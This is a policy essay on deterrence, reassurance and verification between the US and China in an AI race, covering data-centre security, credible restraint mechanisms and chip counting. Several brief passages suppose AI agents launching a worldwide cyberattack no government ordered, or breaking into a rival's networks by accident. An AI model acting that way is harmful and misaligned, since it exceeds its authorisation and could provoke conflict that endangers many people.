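Protecting AI programmes is a newer problem. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) warns that data centres have become more valuable targets for physical attack as government agencies come to rely on the AI tools inside them. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes buildings meant to protect AI models from the most capable foreign governments. These buildings would keep computers in separate compartments, use one-way data links, and have parts of their design checked by mathematical proof. RAND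 thinks builders could start now with proven technology. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* finds that important defences against such governments still lack funding. It proposes a security standard that would begin with today's best practice and get stricter in stages.

Frelinger and Mueller propose a strategy called AGI Rideout, which is built around resilience. In Cold War language, to ride out an attack meant to absorb it and still be able to respond. They want the United States to make its AI industry resilient and to develop ways of countering rivals' AI-enabled weapons as those weapons change. The strategy aims to avoid a disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course the race takes, rather than to win the race or slow it.

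A state that can counter its rival's new weapons also has less to fear from waiting. If Belmor expects to cope with whatever Arva invents, it has less reason to attack before Arva invents it. Frelinger and Mueller wrote their strategy for the United States, but a similar strategy would do more for stability if China followed it.

Mueller's chapter lists the practical options for protection: intercepting attacks, hiding targets, strengthening them, keeping spare capacity at home or in allied countries, and preparing to rebuild. A state pays for most of this whether or not an attack comes, and some of it slows AI research. An AI industry also has many weak points, including its power supply and its staff, and defending most of them may achieve little if the attacker can strike one of the others.

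Even a good defence may fail to deter an attack if the attacker loses little by trying. Suppose Belmor would gain 100 units of value from wrecking Arva's programme. If it would lose 50 units by launching a missile strike, the strike makes sense only if it has a better than even chance of working. If it would lose 1 unit by attempting a hack, the attempt makes sense even with a 2 percent chance of working.

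Protection can also alarm the other side. Mueller thinks most ways of protecting an AI industry are much less threatening than weapons, because they add little offensive power. But if Belmor sees sabotage as its last way to stop Arva, it may want to act before Arva finishes its defences. A rapid hardening programme would then create a window of vulnerability for Belmor. Arva could reduce this danger by building its defences gradually while reassuring Belmor.

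Mueller also counts preemption as a form of protection, in which a state destroys its rival's means of attack before the rival can use them. He warns that this could trigger a major war between the United States and China. It would also confirm the fears that the other measures are meant to calm.

### Making an attack more costly

The United States and China already pay for large armed forces, so threatening retaliation may be cheaper than protecting every computing centre. But a threat to retaliate in kind would often be too weak, because a state that is losing the AI race might gladly sacrifice its own data centres to destroy the leader's. Mueller concludes that a state would probably have to threaten something worse than damage to the attacker's AI industry.

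That threat is believable against a large missile attack, but much less so against a small act of sabotage, which nobody would expect to lead to nuclear war. A government can try to make its threat clearer by announcing exactly what it would punish, but the rival may then feel safe doing anything just short of that. The government may also not want to carry out the threat if the rival does what it prohibited. Mueller points out that American and Russian leaders have often backed away from such threats in the past decade.

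Another option he mentions is to put likely targets near civilians, so that an attack looks more likely to escalate. This location would best discourage an attack, but an attack there would also do the most harm. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend placing targets away from civilians under MAIM.

Covert attacks are harder to deter, because a state cannot punish an attacker it cannot identify. Suppose Belmor gains 10 from sabotaging Arva but loses 30 if Arva traces the attack and retaliates. If Arva can trace 40 percent of attacks, Belmor's expected loss is 12, so it does better to hold back. If Arva can trace only 20 percent, the expected loss falls to 6 and Belmor does better to attack.

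Arva could respond by accepting weaker evidence. It might then punish Belmor after 60 percent of attacks, but also after 30 percent of training runs that failed by accident. Attacking would therefore raise Belmor's risk of punishment by only 30 percentage points, an expected loss of 9. That is more than the 6 it faced before but less than the 10 it could gain, so Belmor should still attack.

The difficulty may grow if AI systems can carry out attacks that no government ordered. In another exercise from the RAND series that Predd and colleagues describe, participants had to recommend an American response to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They found they needed to establish who or what was responsible before they could shape an international response.

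Mueller considers better tools for tracing attacks clearly desirable, since they help deterrence without threatening anyone who does not attack. But investigators sometimes need access to a rival's networks, and the rival could misread the intrusion. Missiles and cyber weapons kept for retaliation raise the same worry on a larger scale, because their owner could also use them first.

### How a leader could make its promises believable

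Neither protection nor retaliation removes the fear that a rival will become too strong to resist. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could credibly promise not to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival, even if it could do so easily. They call this policy "restraint". Under it, the United States could still compete and grow richer, and would give up only the option of destroying a rival's independence.

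Most promises do little to reassure a rival, because an aggressive government would make them too. Suppose an aggressive Arva would gain 50 by subduing Belmor once it had the power. If Arva spends 20 today on a gesture of goodwill, Belmor learns nothing, because an aggressive Arva would also pay 20 to avoid being attacked before it was ready. If Arva instead puts up 60 that it will lose only if it subdues Belmor, even an aggressive Arva does better to keep its word. Patell and Guest's models also imply that the penalty for breaking the promise has to be at least as large as the gain, which AI could make enormous.

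Leaders can also change their minds or lose office, so even if Arva's government is sincere today, Belmor can't be sure how Arva will act later. Suppose Belmor would lose 20 by fighting now and 100 by being subdued later. It should then wait only if it sees no more than a 20 percent chance that Arva will turn aggressive.

The simplest way to reassure a rival is to make a public promise. Leaders who break one may lose support at home and trust abroad, but American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other countries might no longer be able to punish a state with overwhelming power. Private assurances are even weaker, because leaders risk nothing by giving them. Regular talks can still show whether American aims are changing and whether the rival feels reassured.

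Changes to government institutions could make a promise not to strike first somewhat more credible. The United States could appoint officials with a record of restraint, write strict rules for military use of AI, or reveal more to Congress about secret weapons developed with AI. Congress could insist on being consulted before a first strike, but a law modeled on a 2014 bill might not cover an attack by AI-designed weapons. That bill covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week. An attack by AI-designed weapons might involve no troops and be over in a day. Special rules for AI weapons could also backfire by leading a rival to think such weapons were nearly ready.

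Developers could also build restraint into AI systems, for example by adding respect for other countries' sovereignty to a model specification, the document that sets out how a system should behave. But training does not reliably make systems follow these documents, and someone with access to a finished model can cheaply undo some of that training. Special chips might stop AI systems from gaining particular dangerous abilities, but they could take several years to develop. Even a system with no obvious military skills might help invent something its owner could use as a weapon, or help build a successor without the same limits.

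Patell and Guest also describe three more speculative mechanisms:

- *Escrow* means giving something valuable to a third party, which keeps it if the United States breaks its promise. For example, the United States could put many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. It would be hard to decide how much to hand over, and a state strong enough to subdue its rivals might be able to take the chips back.
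- *Active shields* are weapons that work only after an enemy attacks. Rivals would need proof that the United States had few other weapons, and either side might learn to fool the sensors. A weapon that shuts itself off when it enters a rival's territory would be simpler, because it only has to know where it is.
- *Automatic degradation* would lock or destroy important American assets if sensors detected an American first strike. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had a similar structure, since UN sanctions would return automatically after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to prevent it. An enemy might try to trigger the penalty by faking evidence of an attack.

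Patell and Guest think restraint is hardest to demonstrate when a rival is certain that the United States alone will gain a decisive strategic advantage and believes that it would want to use it. They think a combination of major policy changes and technical breakthroughs might still make a promise of restraint credible. But this case would need the strongest mechanisms, and they think the United States is very unlikely to accept those today. They are also not sure that it should.

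Smaller measures could still help if a rival doubts that the other side will gain overwhelming power. If Belmor thought Arva had only an even chance of gaining such power, Belmor could tolerate a 40 percent chance that Arva would abuse it, instead of 20 percent. Modest reassurance might then be enough to keep Belmor from attacking.

### Restraint on both sides and a share of the benefits

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by the RAND political scientist Michael Mazarr, proposes a mutual arrangement called Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. The United States would also gather better intelligence on AI, avoid falling decisively behind, and prepare its whole society to withstand AI-related attacks and accidents. Mazarr knows that promises alone would achieve little because the two countries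 barely trust each other. He relies mainly on resilience, which he hopes would play the role that secure retaliatory forces played in the Cold War.

Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small advances, at different times in different fields. In that case, neither side would face a single moment after which resistance was hopeless. He accepts that leaders might again be tempted to attack if progress came in one jump. Another difficulty with his plan is that if both countries refuse to fall behind, each will keep reacting to the other's advances, and an effort to keep up may look like an effort to win.

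A leader can also make waiting more attractive to a rival by sharing what its AI produces. Suppose attacking is worth 30 to Belmor and the peace it expects is worth 20. Arva then needs to add benefits worth more than 10, such as new medicines or use of its AI systems. If Belmor thinks there is only a 50% chance that Arva will keep its promise, the promised benefits have to be worth more than 20.

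Mueller thinks rewards work best when they continue over time and depend on good behaviour. Arva could offer such a reward by letting Belmor use its AI systems over the internet, but it could also cut Belmor off once Arva no longer needed peace. Giving Belmor its own copy of the systems would solve that problem, since Arva could not take it back. But Belmor would also gain any military capabilities the systems had. Mueller suggests that even a joint project between the United States and its allies might reassure China somewhat, if China expected the allies to restrain the United States.

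He also recommends that the leader avoid exaggerating what AGI could do for its military power. The government can control its own statements, but AI companies have strong reasons to make bold claims to investors.

Both sides could go further and stop developing superintelligence, which would prevent the shift in power. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), uses game theory to examine when a pause would serve each country's own interests. It assumes that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, based on surveys of experts.

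In a simplified version of Roussel and colleagues' model, two equal states have an even chance of winning if both pause to work on safety, and a state that races alone is certain to finish first. Losing without a catastrophe is given a value of zero. Under these assumptions, racing against a rival that has paused makes sense unless a catastrophe would be more than about 2.3 times as bad as winning would be good. Roussel and colleagues find that the temptation to race is strongest when the two states are nearly level. For some values, both states would prefer a joint pause to a race, but each still fears that the other will cheat. A pause would also delay or give up any benefits superintelligence might bring.

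### Checking what a rival is building

Promises of restraint and agreements to pause would be more convincing if rivals could check them. In Kreps and colleagues, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why this is unusually difficult for AI. Inspectors can visit a nuclear power plant without learning much about the country's other forces. But the same AI software might plan deliveries for a shop or coordinate drones in a battle. To tell which, inspectors might need to see the algorithms, the training data and how the army used the system, all of which a rival could exploit. Vaynman and Volpe therefore place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, where inspections thorough enough to catch cheating would also reveal too much to a rival.

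Vaynman and Volpe propose making military AI easier to recognise, as happened with long-range missiles. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed these missiles and space rockets in similar ways. By the 1970s they were putting missiles in hardened underground silos, while space rockets stayed above ground, so outsiders could easily tell them apart. Vaynman and Volpe want leading states and companies to form an "AI cartel" that would require military systems to carry digital marks, use special chips or run on separate networks. They expect companies to join to keep government contracts and access to markets. American chemical firms had a similar motive for taking part in the Chemical Weapons Convention, because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year.

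A mark would identify a system as military, but an unmarked system might be military too, since a cheat could leave the mark off. Vaynman and Volpe accept that the scheme depends on cheating bringing only a small, short-lived advantage. It would therefore work best where the fear of a sudden, decisive lead was already weak.

Computing hardware may be easier to monitor than software. Training the most capable AI systems takes large numbers of advanced chips, which only a few factories can make. Big computing centres are also hard to hide. Governments could record chips as they left the factory, and inspectors could later count them without reading any code.

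Patell and Guest point out that a rival would need to believe both that the AI systems it knows about are safe for it and that there are no others. Counting chips would help mainly with the second. But even if inspectors could account for 98 percent of five million chips, the missing 100,000 might support a large secret project. And if better software halved the number of chips needed for a task each year, those 100,000 could do as much after a year as 200,000 could at the start.

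Vaynman and Volpe are sceptical about controlling AI through its supply chain, because Chinese firms such as DeepSeek kept making progress despite American limits on chip sales. But counting a rival's chips with its consent is easier than stopping it from getting any. The stronger objection is that a complete register of computing centres would also be a list of targets. A state that feared attack might refuse to provide the register unless it had already protected its centres or stored spare computers elsewhere.

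### Diplomacy in late 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement. It allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads and up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. China was never part of the treaty. The United States and Russia can now legally put more warheads on missiles they already have, which would let them aim more of them at each other's silos. Without inspections, each also has more reason to plan for the worst.

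Talks on AI between the United States and China have made more progress. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The next day, China's statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, 2026). The next exchange is due by November. Days after the announcement, the Associated Press reported that Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI, so the talks are not evidence that the United States plans to slow down.

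The dialogue goes beyond the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons because it gives officials a reason to keep meeting. The incident channel could help if, for example, an American company's AI agents broke into Chinese networks by accident. Washington could explain that it was an accident before Beijing concluded that the United States was sabotaging China's AI programme. But a government that had ordered the attack would offer the same explanation. To be believed, Washington might have to hand over records of what the agents did, and those records could also show China how the company's systems work.
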